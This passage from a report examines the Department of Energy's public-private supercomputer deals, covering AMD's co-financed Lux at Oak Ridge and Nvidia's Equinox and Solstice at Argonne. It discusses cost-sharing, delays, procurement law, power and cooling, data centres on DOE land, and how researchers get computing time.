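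Payments seem to go in both directions. Oak Ridge pays for the lease, and Lockwood understands that AMD buys time from Oak Ridge "on some sort of cost recovery basis", meaning a price that covers the laboratory's costs without a profit. This fits OLCF's description of the second half of the machine as reserved for paid access. Neither side has published the amounts.

Oracle was originally a third partner. In the first version of its announcement, ORNL said Lux would use Oracle's cloud infrastructure, but Lockwood noticed that all references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026. A timeline in the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) lists only AMD as a partner, so Oracle probably has no part in the finished machine.

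The table compares these arrangements with those for Discovery.

| | Discovery | Lux | Equinox and Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of supplier | Competition | Agreement with AMD | Agreement with Nvidia and Oracle |
| Capital | DOE | DOE and AMD, shares undisclosed | DOE and companies, shares undisclosed |
| Owner of the hardware | Undisclosed; bidders received a draft lease | The lessor, name undisclosed | Undisclosed |
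| Site | Oak Ridge | Oak Ridge | Argonne |
| Power and staff | Oak Ridge | Oak Ridge | Undisclosed, though DOE has asked Congress for operating money |
| Computing time | DOE's users | Half for the Genesis Mission, half for AMD and paying partners | Shared, split undisclosed |

### What each side gains

AMD will use some of its time on Lux for development and testing. A chip maker can test a single server in-house, but some faults appear only when thousands of GPUs work on one job for days. AMD also has to catch up with Nvidia in software.

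Lux is also a way for AMD to find customers, because a team whose programs already run well on it has one less reason to choose Nvidia for its next computer. AMD will offer part of the machine's time to new partners and help them tune their programs. In July, AMD invited researchers with funded projects to email it, hoping to build "repeatable success stories" with them.

When a company co-finances a machine, DOE pays only part of the price and gets a bigger machine than it could buy alone. Suppose DOE could afford 250 nodes. It could buy them and use them all the time, or it could pay for half of a 500-node machine and use the whole machine half the time. DOE would get the same number of node-hours either way, but on the shared machine a research team could occasionally run a job on 500 nodes at once.

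Co-investment saves DOE money only if AMD contributes more than its share of the machine's time is worth. If DOE pays half the cost and gets half the time, each node-hour costs it the same as if it had bought the whole machine. AMD could contribute more because it can make a GPU for much less than it charges customers, and it may value the testing and publicity more than it would value the same hours on a rented machine. Outsiders would need to see the terms of the deal to tell whether it did.

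### Selling half of Lux's time

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility puts Lux's capacity at 3.5 million node-hours a year. That is about 21% less than the 4.45 million node-hours its roughly 508 nodes would supply if they ran for all 8,760 hours of the year. The difference equals the full-year output of 108 nodes.

Some of the gap is easy to explain. OLCF says it may dedicate some nodes to persistent services, and those nodes can't take ordinary jobs because the services must always be available. Other nodes will be under repair or waiting for their next job. The total of 3.5 million is also almost exactly what 400 nodes would supply if they never stopped, and OLCF may have chosen it as an amount it could safely promise.

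The Genesis Mission gets half of the computing time, 1.75 million node-hours, which is equivalent to having 200 nodes, or 1,600 GPUs, all year. AMD and paying partners get the other half.

A partner has to commit to at least 175,000 node-hours per six months. OLCF says this is roughly equivalent to using 400 nodes for 18 days, spread over the six months, or 40 nodes continuously. The paid half of the machine provides only 875,000 node-hours in six months, which is enough for at most five customers, and fewer once AMD has taken what it needs.

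OLCF slightly overstates how unusual Lux is when it claims that no other system offers large-scale GPU access without a long-term reserved commitment. Cloud companies rent out clusters of several hundred GPUs for days or weeks, and six months is itself a fairly long commitment. But it is unusual to be able to use 3,200 connected GPUs for only a few days. Projects can start in any month and last up to five years.

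OLCF says it charges "the DOE User Facility rate" but doesn't give a dollar figure. DOE's user facilities generally set their fees for proprietary work to recover the full cost of providing it. The minimum purchase amounts to 1.4 million GPU-hours, which at $2 an hour, for example, would cost $2.8 million. This would include storage on Orion, Oak Ridge's shared file system, which a cloud company would normally charge for separately.

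The rate also determines whether the public subsidises AMD and its customers. Unless it covers the full cost of the lease, electricity, staff and building, Oak Ridge is selling computing below cost and competing with private cloud companies that have to pay all these costs themselves.

### Lux was late, but still fast

AMD (2025) and the Department of Energy (DOE), in *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025), both promised that Lux would be deployed in early 2026. DOE said the new partnership model would cut the time to set up a supercomputer from years to months.

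By May, Oak Ridge's target for Lux was July, according to GovCIO. In early June, OLCF was still describing Lux in the future tense. A July press release in StorageNewsletter's *AMD AAI 2026* (2026) gave October as the expected start for funded projects, and AMD's photographs from that month show a machine under construction. Lux was running by 16 November, when it entered the TOP500. It isn't clear whether any funded projects started in October as planned.

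If "early 2026" meant the end of March, Lux was about seven and a half months late. A later version of ORNL's announcement gives the deployment date only as "in 2026", which was correct.

Thirteen months is still quick for DOE. Discovery will take about four years from the request for proposals to delivery. But co-investment explains only part of the difference. Lux uses the MI355X, which AMD had been selling since mid-2025, whereas Discovery needs a chip that AMD was still designing. Lux is also much smaller. And the 13 months exclude the negotiations before the announcement, while Discovery's four years include more than a year of competition.

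A direct agreement can avoid that competition, so the new model probably saved about a year. Choosing a finished chip saved more time, and DOE could have done that with an ordinary tender.

### Equinox and Solstice

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) sets out three stages for the Argonne agreement. Oracle would immediately give DOE's researchers access to Nvidia GPUs it already had. Equinox would follow with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, and then Solstice with 100,000. DOE wants researchers to use the two machines to train new frontier models for open science, and then build AI agents on those models.

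NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026. Marshall (2025) noted in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* that DOE had given no delivery date for Solstice and no cost for the project.

Equinox missed its target date. In late June, Argonne National Laboratory was still planning both machines, with Equinox due to go into its existing computing building. But in May, *NVIDIA, DOE Build 100K-GPU Supercomputer for Science*, from gentic news, had reported that Equinox was "now being stood up".

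Argonne's account is probably more reliable, because the laboratory would know whether 10,000 GPUs were being installed there. But Equinox may be further along than Argonne's page suggests, since laboratory web pages can go out of date. In November, a caption on OLCF's page about Lux still said the machine would arrive "within the next six months", next to the news of its place on the TOP500. Neither Argonne nor DOE appears to have announced that Equinox is running.

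Argonne National Laboratory is also getting three smaller machines, Minerva, Janus and Tara, through an existing partnership with Nvidia, HPE and the technology supplier World Wide Technology. The machines are mainly for running trained models and for teaching. Argonne says the companies supported the work but does not say whether they gave equipment, discounts or engineers' time.

### A new chip for Solstice

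The plan for Solstice seems to have changed since the announcement. Its 100,000 GPUs are now planned to be Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin instead of Blackwell, according to gentic news and *Powering the next American century*, daily.dev's summary of a public conversation in May between Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Nvidia vice president Ian Buck. Argonne's June description doesn't name a chip.

The change from Blackwell to Rubin GPUs would explain why the published speeds differ so much. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* gave 2,200 exaflops for Equinox and Solstice together. That is 20 petaflops for each of their 110,000 GPUs, which matches Nvidia's advertised FP4 speed for Blackwell. The more recent figure is 5,000 exaflops for Solstice alone, or 50 petaflops per GPU, which matches Rubin.

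Neither total is directly comparable with the 40 exaflops of Lux. Nvidia's figure of 20 petaflops for Blackwell applies only when half the numbers in each small group are zero, so that the chip can skip them. Without this skipping, the speed is about 10 petaflops, similar to that of AMD's MI355X. On that basis, the original Solstice would have been 25 times as fast as Lux because it had 25 times as many GPUs. Nvidia's figure of 50 petaflops for Rubin is for running trained models, and its figure for training them is about 35.

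Rubin may also make Solstice more useful for simulation. Each Rubin chip has a peak FP64 speed of 33 teraflops, so 100,000 of them would have a peak of 3.3 exaflops. The same number of Blackwell chips would have had a peak of 4 exaflops if Argonne got the B200, but only 0.13 exaflops if it got the B300.

The disadvantage is that Solstice would become the fourth planned laboratory machine to depend on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, after Doudna, Mission and Vision. If Nvidia could still replace every GPU in Solstice in May, the machine was evidently not close to delivery.

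### Who will pay for the Argonne machines

Lockwood wrote that it was unclear who was paying for Solstice, where it would be and what exactly it was for. Argonne has since promised to put both machines on its campus. DOE has not said who is paying, except that government and industry will share the investment and the computing power. Verdict reported that companies would also contribute use cases, so they presumably expect to run some of their own work on the machines.

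The Department of Energy (DOE) almost certainly can't afford Solstice from its normal computing budget. At $30,000 per GPU, a cautious assumption for a new Nvidia chip, the GPUs alone would cost $3 billion. DOE requested $1.1044 billion for 2027 for its entire Advanced Scientific Computing Research programme, which pays for the civilian computing centres and for research in mathematics, networks and quantum computing.

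Companies or their lenders would therefore have to provide most of the capital, and they would want it back. They could rent the machine to DOE over several years, use it themselves, or sell time on it to others. The more they use it or sell time to others, the less time is left for scientists. Lux's equal split may therefore not be a good guide to Solstice, and DOE's researchers could end up with access to far fewer GPUs than the number announced.

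Machines that companies help finance still need public money. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that DOE had requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum to support Lux, Equinox and Solstice. The money would pay for operating the machines, upgrading the laboratories' infrastructure and some work on quantum computing, though AIP's account doesn't give the share for quantum computing. The total is more than DOE requested for the entire Advanced Scientific Computing Research programme.

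DOE wants to take this money from funds that Congress gave to hydrogen projects under President Biden, so it doesn't count towards the department's headline budget. The House energy and water spending bill left the new office without funding, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). If the final budget does the same, DOE will have to pay for Lux's running costs from other programmes, and its share of the Argonne machines will be in doubt. Congress did fund related work in a 2025 tax law, which DOE says provided money for cloud computing and AI models, to be developed with private partners.

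### Legal authority and competition

DOE's announcements don't say which law allowed it to make these agreements. The Argonne announcement mentions two executive orders, one on data-centre permits and one on AI policy. An executive order can direct officials, but it can't provide money or override procurement law. The order that set up the Genesis Mission directed Wright to create standard ways of working with companies that have advanced AI or computing, but President Trump signed it about four weeks after DOE announced the agreements.

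DOE has several existing powers that could cover parts of the arrangement:

- A laboratory's contractor can lease equipment under its own purchasing system, which DOE has to approve.
- A user agreement allows a company to pay for time at a DOE facility and keep its results private.
- A cooperative research and development agreement allows a laboratory and a company to share staff and equipment on a joint project.
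- An "other transaction" allows DOE to sign research agreements without following most procurement rules.

Lux looks like a combination of the first two, with Oak Ridge leasing the machine and AMD paying as a user.

The rules on competition are looser for laboratory contractors such as UT-Battelle than for federal agencies. UT-Battelle's purchases are not legally federal procurements. DOE expects its contractors to use competition effectively, but they don't have to follow all the federal procurement rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional agency that rules on complaints from losing bidders, generally doesn't hear complaints about purchases by laboratory contractors.

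DOE probably held no open competition for Lux. Its announcement describes Discovery as the result of a competitive procurement and Lux as a "new commonsense approach". In May, Wright said of such partnerships that "we don't go through a long process" and that the two sides simply look for an agreement that works for both.

DOE still plans to buy computers competitively. Its March 2026 timeline includes ALCF-4, Argonne's successor to Aurora, as a machine separate from the co-financed computers, which are so far additions to the ordinary programme.

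### Objections to the model

Without bids, DOE can't know whether it could have got better terms. Another company might have offered 60% of the machine's time for the same money, or a chip that suited the laboratory's programs better. A direct agreement with AMD was certain to produce a machine with AMD's chips, whereas Oak Ridge could compare the bidders' benchmark predictions in the competition for Discovery.

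Wright defends this by saying that the government won't design or build the biggest machines itself, and that both sides have to be fast and flexible. This is a good argument for working with companies, but not for sparing them a competition. A stronger argument would be that a few months matter a lot when a GPU is out of date within two or three years. A short competition for a finished chip might have taken only a few months.

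The lack of published terms is a more serious problem, and an easier one to fix. DOE's only cost figure combines Lux with Discovery. To judge the agreement, you would need to know what Oak Ridge pays for the lease and for how long, what AMD pays for its time, and who keeps the machine at the end. The Genesis Mission gets about 14 million GPU-hours a year from Lux. Renting that much elsewhere at $2 an hour would cost $28 million a year, so at that price Lux would be good value if it cost DOE less than that each year after AMD's payments.

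AMD has a legitimate reason to keep some of this private, because other customers would cite any discount in their own negotiations. That reason doesn't apply to the price of a node-hour, which Oak Ridge has to tell every prospective partner anyway.

Co-investment could also make the laboratories more dependent on their suppliers. Oak Ridge chose AMD chips for Frontier, Lux and Discovery, and each AMD machine makes it more expensive to move the laboratory's software to another company's hardware. DOE as a whole is less dependent on AMD, since Argonne is working with Nvidia. But a laboratory has less control over a machine's design if it accepts whichever one a company is willing to help pay for. The company could also withdraw. If AMD stopped buying time on Lux after two years, Oak Ridge would have to find other customers or pay for AMD's half itself.

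The objection that half of Lux is closed to public research holds only if DOE is paying for more than half of the machine. Scientists could certainly use the time, but if AMD really pays for its half, they lose nothing, because DOE would not have had the money for those nodes.

Congress does not appear to have opened a public inquiry into either agreement. DOE's inspector general and GAO can both audit them, although GAO wouldn't normally hear a rival supplier's complaint. DOE has mostly answered its critics in general terms, by pointing to the speed of the new model, and it did not respond when Marshall asked for comment on the Argonne project.

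## Power, cooling and sites

Oak Ridge's contribution to the Lux agreement included a building with spare electricity and cooling. Lux probably needs about 8 megawatts. Nvidia expects Solstice, the largest planned machine, to need 200 megawatts, more than twice what El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora together draw when running Linpack. DOE is also offering some of its land to private companies, which plan data centres several times larger than Solstice.

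### From the substation to the chip

Electricity for Aurora reaches Argonne at 138,000 volts. Utilities use high voltages because they deliver the same power with less current, and the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. Aurora's 39 megawatts require about 160 amps in each of three wires at 138,000 volts, compared with about 47,000 amps at 480 volts.

The transformers in a substation lower the voltage, typically to around 13,000 volts, and smaller ones near the machine room lower it to a few hundred. Inside the cabinets, rectifiers turn the alternating current into direct current, and converters then lower the voltage in steps to less than one volt at the GPU. The MI355X in Lux can use 1,400 watts, so at that voltage it draws more than 1,400 amps. The last converter has to sit right beside the chip, because even a short strip of copper wastes a lot of power at that current.

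Each power conversion step loses some electricity. Oak Ridge engineers who built ExaDigiT, a computer model of Frontier's power and cooling, calculated that conversion inside the cabinets wastes about 1.1 megawatts on average, or nearly 7% of what the machine draws.

ComEd, the utility for northern Illinois, built a 138-kilovolt substation at Argonne to support Aurora, and designed it to supply several of the laboratory's existing facilities too. It is ComEd's third substation on the campus and was still under construction in July 2022, according to T&D World's *New ComEd Substation Brings Science to Life at Argonne National Laboratory* (2022).

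Laboratories usually provide backup batteries and generators for the storage, network and cooling controls, but not for the computing nodes. Backup power for 25 megawatts of computing would be expensive, and a simulation interrupted by a power failure can restart from its last saved state. Commercial cloud companies can't let power failures interrupt their customers' work, so their buildings need much more backup equipment.

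### Cooling with warm water

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. Fans can't remove it fast enough from the densest cabinets, so engineers attach a metal plate to each chip and pump water through channels in the plate. A heat exchanger transfers the heat from this water to a second loop of water, which runs to a cooling tower outside. There, some of the water evaporates and cools the rest.

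Frontier's pumps move about 6,000 gallons (23,000 litres) of water a minute. At that rate, 25 megawatts of heat warm the water by about 16°C. The water enters at around 30°C, which is cool enough because a GPU can safely run much hotter than that.

Cooling a supercomputer with warm water saves electricity because cooling towers can usually supply the water without chillers. Towers cool water by evaporation, which can't bring it below the wet-bulb temperature. That temperature reaches about 25°C on a humid summer day in Tennessee, so a tower there can supply water at 30°C almost all year. A machine that needed water at 10°C would also need chillers, which work like giant refrigerators. A good chiller moves about six units of heat for each unit of electricity, so cooling Frontier this way would take roughly 4 megawatts.

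Nvidia has designed its Vera Rubin servers to accept cooling water at 45°C. In most climates, dry coolers can supply water at that temperature by blowing outside air over pipes, without evaporating any water. This could save a great deal of water at Solstice. If evaporation carried away all the heat from 200 megawatts, it would use about 7 million litres of water a day, nearly three Olympic swimming pools.

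### Power usage effectiveness

Engineers measure a facility's energy overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole facility uses divided by the energy its computers use. A perfect score is 1. At a PUE of 1.5, a 25-megawatt machine needs another 12.5 megawatts for cooling, lighting and losses in the building's power supply.

The laboratories do well on this measure. Oak Ridge has reported a PUE of about 1.03 for Frontier, so its overhead is less than a megawatt. The National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, measured a yearly average of 1.036 in its computing centre, which also warms offices with its waste heat. NERSC's PUE is below 1.1, partly because the air around San Francisco Bay is cool. In surveys by the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, the average PUE is above 1.5, though that includes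 many old and half-empty buildings.

A low PUE doesn't prove that a computer is efficient. The 7% that Frontier loses in its cabinets counts as energy used by the computer, so it doesn't raise the PUE. The PUE would also stay at 1.03 if Oak Ridge replaced Frontier's GPUs with ones that did half as much work for the same electricity.

### What the three largest machines use

The power figures in this table are the ones TOP500 publishes with each machine's Linpack score.

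| Machine | Power during Linpack | Billion FP64 operations per joule | Main changes to the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 29.7 MW | 61 | Livermore raised its computing centre's supply from 45 to 85 MW and nearly tripled its cooling |
| Frontier | 24.6 MW | 55 | Oak Ridge cleared out the old Titan machine, brought about 40 MW to the room and built a new cooling plant |
| Aurora | 38.7 MW | 26 | Argonne extended its computing building, and ComEd built the substation |

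Aurora uses more than twice as much electricity as El Capitan for the same calculation. This is partly because Aurora was delayed, and Intel designed Aurora's GPUs several years before AMD designed El Capitan's chips.

Machines normally use less power than this, since few programs keep the chips as busy as Linpack does. The ExaDigiT team put Frontier's power use at about 7 megawatts when idle, 28 at its peak and 17 on average. At $60 per megawatt-hour, 17 megawatts costs about $9 million a year, or 3% of the 2026 budget of Oak Ridge's computing centre.

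Livermore finished its upgrade, which cost about $100 million, in 2022, before El Capitan arrived. An ordinary procurement takes long enough for a laboratory to complete such an upgrade before the machine arrives. A 13-month timetable like Lux's is possible only where the power and cooling already exist, so DOE can't repeat it many times without building more substations.

### When thousands of GPUs pause together

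AI training strains a power supply because all the GPUs do the same thing at the same time. They calculate at full power, then use much less while the network combines their results, and then start again. The cycle can take a few seconds or less. An ordinary data centre runs thousands of unrelated jobs, so their swings in power use mostly cancel out.

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 GPUs. Its engineers reported in 2024 that when the GPUs all paused to save their work or wait for one another, the data centre's power demand could change by tens of megawatts at once, stretching the limits of the power grid. If each of Solstice's 100,000 GPUs drew 700 watts less during a pause, demand would fall by 70 megawatts, about three times what Frontier uses on Linpack.

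Power stations can't follow changes this fast. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia warned in 2025 that regular swings in power demand could also match the natural frequencies of the grid or of a generator's shaft. The swings would then build up and could damage equipment.

Operators have several ways to smooth the load:

- Software can give waiting GPUs pointless calculations to do, which keeps the power steady but wastes electricity.
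- The GPUs can raise and lower their power gradually, at some cost in speed.
- Capacitors or batteries can supply short bursts. Nvidia's power supplies for the GB300 store about 65 joules per GPU, enough to run the chip for roughly a twentieth of a second, and Nvidia says that its smoothing features together cut the peak demand on the grid by up to 30%.

A crash is a different problem, because the whole load disappears and may not come back for minutes or hours. The grid has already had a larger sudden loss of demand. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused data centres to switch to their backup supplies, and about 1,500 megawatts of demand vanished within seconds. The operators had to reduce generation quickly to stop the voltage from rising too far. The event had nothing to do with training, but it shows how much demand can disappear when many computers respond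 in the same way.

### How much electricity Solstice would use

Solstice's 100,000 GPUs would need 120 to 200 megawatts, assuming 1.2 to 2 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and its share of the rest of the server. Dion Harris, Nvidia's head of data-centre product marketing, gave a figure at the top of that range, telling Tom's Hardware that the second phase of the Argonne project would provide "200 MW of AI infrastructure". This is plausible for Blackwell chips, since a rack of 72 uses at least 120 kilowatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts per GPU before cooling.

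| Average demand | Electricity per year | Cost at $60 per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 120 MW | 1.05 million MWh | $63 million |
| 150 MW | 1.31 million MWh | $79 million |
| 200 MW | 1.75 million MWh | $105 million |

The electricity bill could easily be higher, because PJM, the grid operator for northern Illinois, also makes its customers pay power stations to be available when demand peaks. For the year from June 2026, that price is about $329 per megawatt per day, or $24 million for 200 megawatts over the year. Electricity would still cost much less than the chips. GPUs worth $3 billion that last five years cost $600 million a year, whether or not anyone uses them, so it would make little sense for Argonne to switch Solstice off to save electricity, except for a few hours when the grid is short of power.

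If Solstice gets Rubin chips, as seems to be the plan, 200 megawatts may not be enough. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs reportedly uses 190 kilowatts or more, so 100,000 GPUs would need about 260 megawatts before cooling. Argonne would then need a bigger supply, fewer GPUs or a limit on the power each one draws.

Solstice would need at least five times as much electricity as Aurora. The substation that ComEd built for Aurora also serves other parts of the laboratory, so it is unlikely to have that much spare capacity. Equinox is much easier to accommodate. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, it would need 20 megawatts, about half as much as Aurora.

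### DOE's claim of 4 zettaflops

A May 2026 DOE presentation on the Genesis Mission, published by Idaho National Laboratory, credits DOE's supercomputers with more than 4 zettaflops (4,000 exaflops) at about 230 megawatts. A footnote says these are "low precision FLOPs", but the presentation does not name the machines or the number format.

The computers that were running had a combined peak of about 200 exaflops, or 5% of the claimed total. Lux has a peak of 40 exaflops in FP4, and El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier add roughly another 150, each measured in the shortest floating-point format its chips support. Almost all of the other 95% must come from Solstice, which Argonne was still planning.

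Judging by the power, DOE was probably counting a Solstice with Rubin chips in the presentation, at their FP4 speed for running trained models. Four thousand exaflops at 230 megawatts is 17 exaflops per megawatt, close to the 19 or so implied by Rubin's advertised 50 petaflops in FP4. The original plan for Equinox and Solstice was for 2,200 exaflops in FP4 from about 220 megawatts, or 10 per megawatt, and that already relied on skipping zeros.

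The figure also can't include every machine, because Solstice at 200 megawatts and the three exascale computers at their Linpack power would need 293 megawatts. Solstice, Equinox and Lux would need about 228 megawatts, so the figure may cover only the machines that companies are helping to pay for. This is a guess, and the speeds don't match exactly, because Solstice alone would reach 5,000 exaflops with Rubin chips.

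The claim is therefore best read as a plan. It is also of little use for judging simulation performance. El Capitan achieves 0.06 FP64 exaflops per megawatt on Linpack, nearly 300 times less than DOE's ratio, mostly because FP64 arithmetic is much more demanding.

### Private data centres on DOE land

DOE also leases federal land to companies for their own AI data centres, under a separate programme. Many DOE sites date from the Manhattan Project or the Cold War and still have high-capacity power lines, water supplies and a lot of empty land. In April 2025 DOE listed 16 possible sites and said it wanted data centres to begin operating by the end of 2027, according to Axios' *DOE eyes 16 federal sites for possible AI data centers* (2025).

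In July 2025 the Department of Energy (DOE) chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River as sites for AI data centers. According to its announcement, *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, the sites have room for power stations as well as computers. That autumn DOE invited proposals for Idaho, Oak Ridge and Savannah River, but it had not yet done so for Paducah when Nuclear News published *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025).

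| Site | Developer | Size of data centre | Planned power | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra Energy for the power | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas and up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Developers chosen; lease not yet signed in August 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum, with DC BLOX | 1 GW | About 2 GW, from gas first and nuclear later | Lease negotiations announced in July 2026 |
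| Idaho | None announced | Not set | DOE prefers new nuclear, geothermal and storage | Selection was due in December 2025 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | Not set | Not set | DOE turning proposals down for now (August 2026) |

The Paducah site, which enriched uranium until 2013, is the furthest along. Brookfield, an investment firm, would build and run the data centre, and NextEra would own the power station. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) values the project at more than $100 billion, all of it private. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, 1.8 gigawatts would run 900,000 GPUs, nine times as many as Solstice. DOE expects construction to finish in 2031.

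The developers will build beside one of the government's longest clean-up jobs. DOE expects the work at Paducah, which includes treating a large plume of contaminated groundwater, to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). DOE had announced a similar data center project in March at Portsmouth, a former enrichment plant in Ohio that wasn't one of the four sites.

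The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has picked the engineering contractor Amentum for lease negotiations at Savannah River, which once made plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons. The agency's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) states that the selection isn't a final lease. Gas would power the site until nuclear reactors could take over, but NNSA gives no date for the change. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reports that the digital infrastructure supplier DC BLOX belongs to a coalition with Google and the steelmaker Nucor that promotes nuclear power in South Carolina.

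Idaho has offered the most land, about 44,000 acres. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* gives priority to applicants who bring new kinds of power, such as advanced reactors, or who store cold underground for later use. Part of the land has already been studied as a site for a group of small reactors that NuScale cancelled in 2023. DOE planned to choose developers by 19 December 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *RadWaste & Materials Monitor Vol. 18 No. 34*, but it doesn't appear to have named any.

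### Permits and local objections

After DOE chooses a developer, the two have to agree on a lease, and DOE has to review the project's environmental effects because the land is federal. Gas turbines need air-pollution permits, and a commercial reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. At Paducah, Kentucky's utility regulator also has to approve the agreement to supply power.

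President Trump ordered agencies in July 2025 to speed up federal permitting for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts. Solstice is big enough to fall under the order. The order can shorten federal reviews, but it can't make state regulators approve a project or get gas turbines delivered sooner. A laboratory machine that goes into an existing building is much easier to approve, because DOE has standing exemptions from detailed review for ordinary equipment.

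Many of the objections are about electricity bills. If a utility builds power stations and lines for a data centre, its other customers may have to pay for some of them. DOE responds that each project will bring its own power supply. According to the Paducah announcement, the project will provide more generation and storage than the campus needs, and the excess will go to the regional grid.

The Kentucky campus would have little spare generation. Batteries only store electricity, so the new generation is 2 gigawatts for a campus that may use 1.8. If a 500-megawatt gas unit stopped for repairs while the campus was at full load, the site would be 300 megawatts short. Batteries could cover the shortfall for some hours, but then the campus would have to cut its use or draw on the grid. The state's regulator will need to decide who pays to keep that grid power available.

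Carbon emissions are another concern. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so 1.8 gigawatts running all year would emit nearly 6 million tonnes.

Data centres face opposition around Oak Ridge. DOE had offered two pieces of land there, of 95 and 150 acres. The larger included part of a national historical park where the K-25 plant once enriched uranium for atomic bombs. Companies sent in proposals before the December 2025 deadline. *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, by Pounds, reports that by August 2026 DOE was turning them down to concentrate on its leases at Paducah and Portsmouth, according to its spokesman Ben Williams. Williams said DOE hadn't ruled out data centres at Oak Ridge in the future.

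Anderson and Roane, the two counties around Oak Ridge, have moved to ban new data centres for two years, and an environmental group in Knoxville wants an 18-month national pause. Local opposition may not have driven DOE away, since the only reason Williams gave was the need to focus DOE's resources, and Pounds notes that the county bans don't apply within the city of Oak Ridge. DOE also has other uses for the area. Its *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State* (2026) presents Oak Ridge as a centre for the nuclear industry, where companies on former federal land have announced about $10 billion of investment.

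### Why a leased site is not a laboratory machine

DOE acts much like a landlord in these projects. At Oak Ridge or Argonne, the laboratory's staff operate the computers and researchers can apply for time. At Paducah, Brookfield would run the data centre, and the announcement does not reserve any of it for science. A company could use the whole campus to train commercial models or run chatbots.

The laboratories might still get computing or power from the leases. In Idaho, DOE expects projects to be viable without direct government funding, but applicants may discuss providing DOE with either, according to *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025). Even 1% of the power of a campus the size of Paducah's would be 18 megawatts, about twice what Lux uses. Until a lease includes such a share, the leased sites' gigawatts should not count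 toward any total of DOE's own computing power.

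## Running the machines: access, scheduling, failures and security

Scientists compete for time on the laboratories' own machines and don't pay for it, unlike companies renting time in a commercial data centre. They wait in a queue to use it and lose some of it when hardware breaks. The security rules they must follow depend mostly on what they are studying.

### From proposal to result

Neutron stars are too dense for physicists to reproduce their insides in a laboratory, so a team from MIT used Frontier to calculate how the pressure there depends on density. OLCF's *Milestones in high-performance computing and scientific discovery mark an impactful year* (2025) reports that the calculations ran almost continuously for eight months.

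Projects of this size usually get their time from INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update* (Martin, 2025) describes it as the main way for scientists to get time on the country's fastest supercomputers. Researchers from universities, government laboratories and companies can apply, and they don't need DOE funding. Oak Ridge and Argonne hold one competition a year. The call for 2027 appeared in OLCF's *April 2026* (2026), about nine months before the winners can start.

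INCITE applicants must explain why the science matters, how many node-hours they need and why a smaller machine wouldn't do. They must also show that their code still runs efficiently on a large part of the machine. Outside scientists judge the research, and staff at the computing centres judge whether the code is ready.

Researchers can also get computing time through two other main routes. DOE itself chooses the projects for the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which favours work close to its own priorities. AIwire's *Argonne Leadership Computing Facility* (2026) lists 25 ALCC projects on Argonne's machines for the year from July 2025. Each centre's director has a reserve of time, partly for teams that need to test and improve their programs before entering the bigger competitions.

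Awards from the reserve are much smaller, averaging 28,800 node-hours on Frontier in 2024 (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025, *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment*). That is about three hours on the whole machine. Spread over eight months, an average award would have kept only five nodes busy, so the MIT team almost certainly had an award from one of the larger programmes.

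The table compares the three programmes. The figures for Polaris, an older Argonne machine with 560 nodes, come from ALCF's *2024 Operational Assessment Report*. Aurora is missing because it didn't open until January 2025.

| Programme | Who chooses | Award year | Planned share of Frontier | Actual share of Frontier, 2024 | Actual share of Polaris, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Oak Ridge and Argonne, with outside reviewers | January to December | 60% | 62% | 63% |
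| ALCC | DOE | July to June | 30% | 28% | 14% |
| Director's reserve | The computing centre | Flexible, usually up to a year | 10% | 10% | 23% |

The centres watch how quickly each project uses its time, because unused node-hours can't be saved for later. At Oak Ridge, an INCITE team whose project is ending can keep running for an extra month in January. This helps the team finish and keeps the machine busy while the new year's projects get started.

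The Genesis Mission is a newer route to computing time. It has half of the time on Lux, and Argonne National Laboratory lists Aurora, Polaris and an AI inference service among the systems that support it. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility explains how paying partners can apply to use Lux, but not how DOE divides the Genesis Mission's half among projects. It is therefore unclear whether a scientist outside the mission's existing teams could compete for that time, as they can for time awarded through INCITE.

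### How far demand exceeds supply

In late 2023, Oak Ridge decided to keep its Summit supercomputer running for one more year and held an unusual competition for time on it. It received 169 proposals and gave time to 108, turning down about a third even though the machine was five years old and about to close.

But the successful teams didn't keep Summit full. Abraham and colleagues report that its nodes ran jobs for only 73% of the time they were available in 2024. INCITE teams were also slow to use their time on Frontier that year. In October, Oak Ridge stopped penalising INCITE projects that went over their allocation, as long as they stayed below 125% of it, so that faster teams could use the time slower ones had left.

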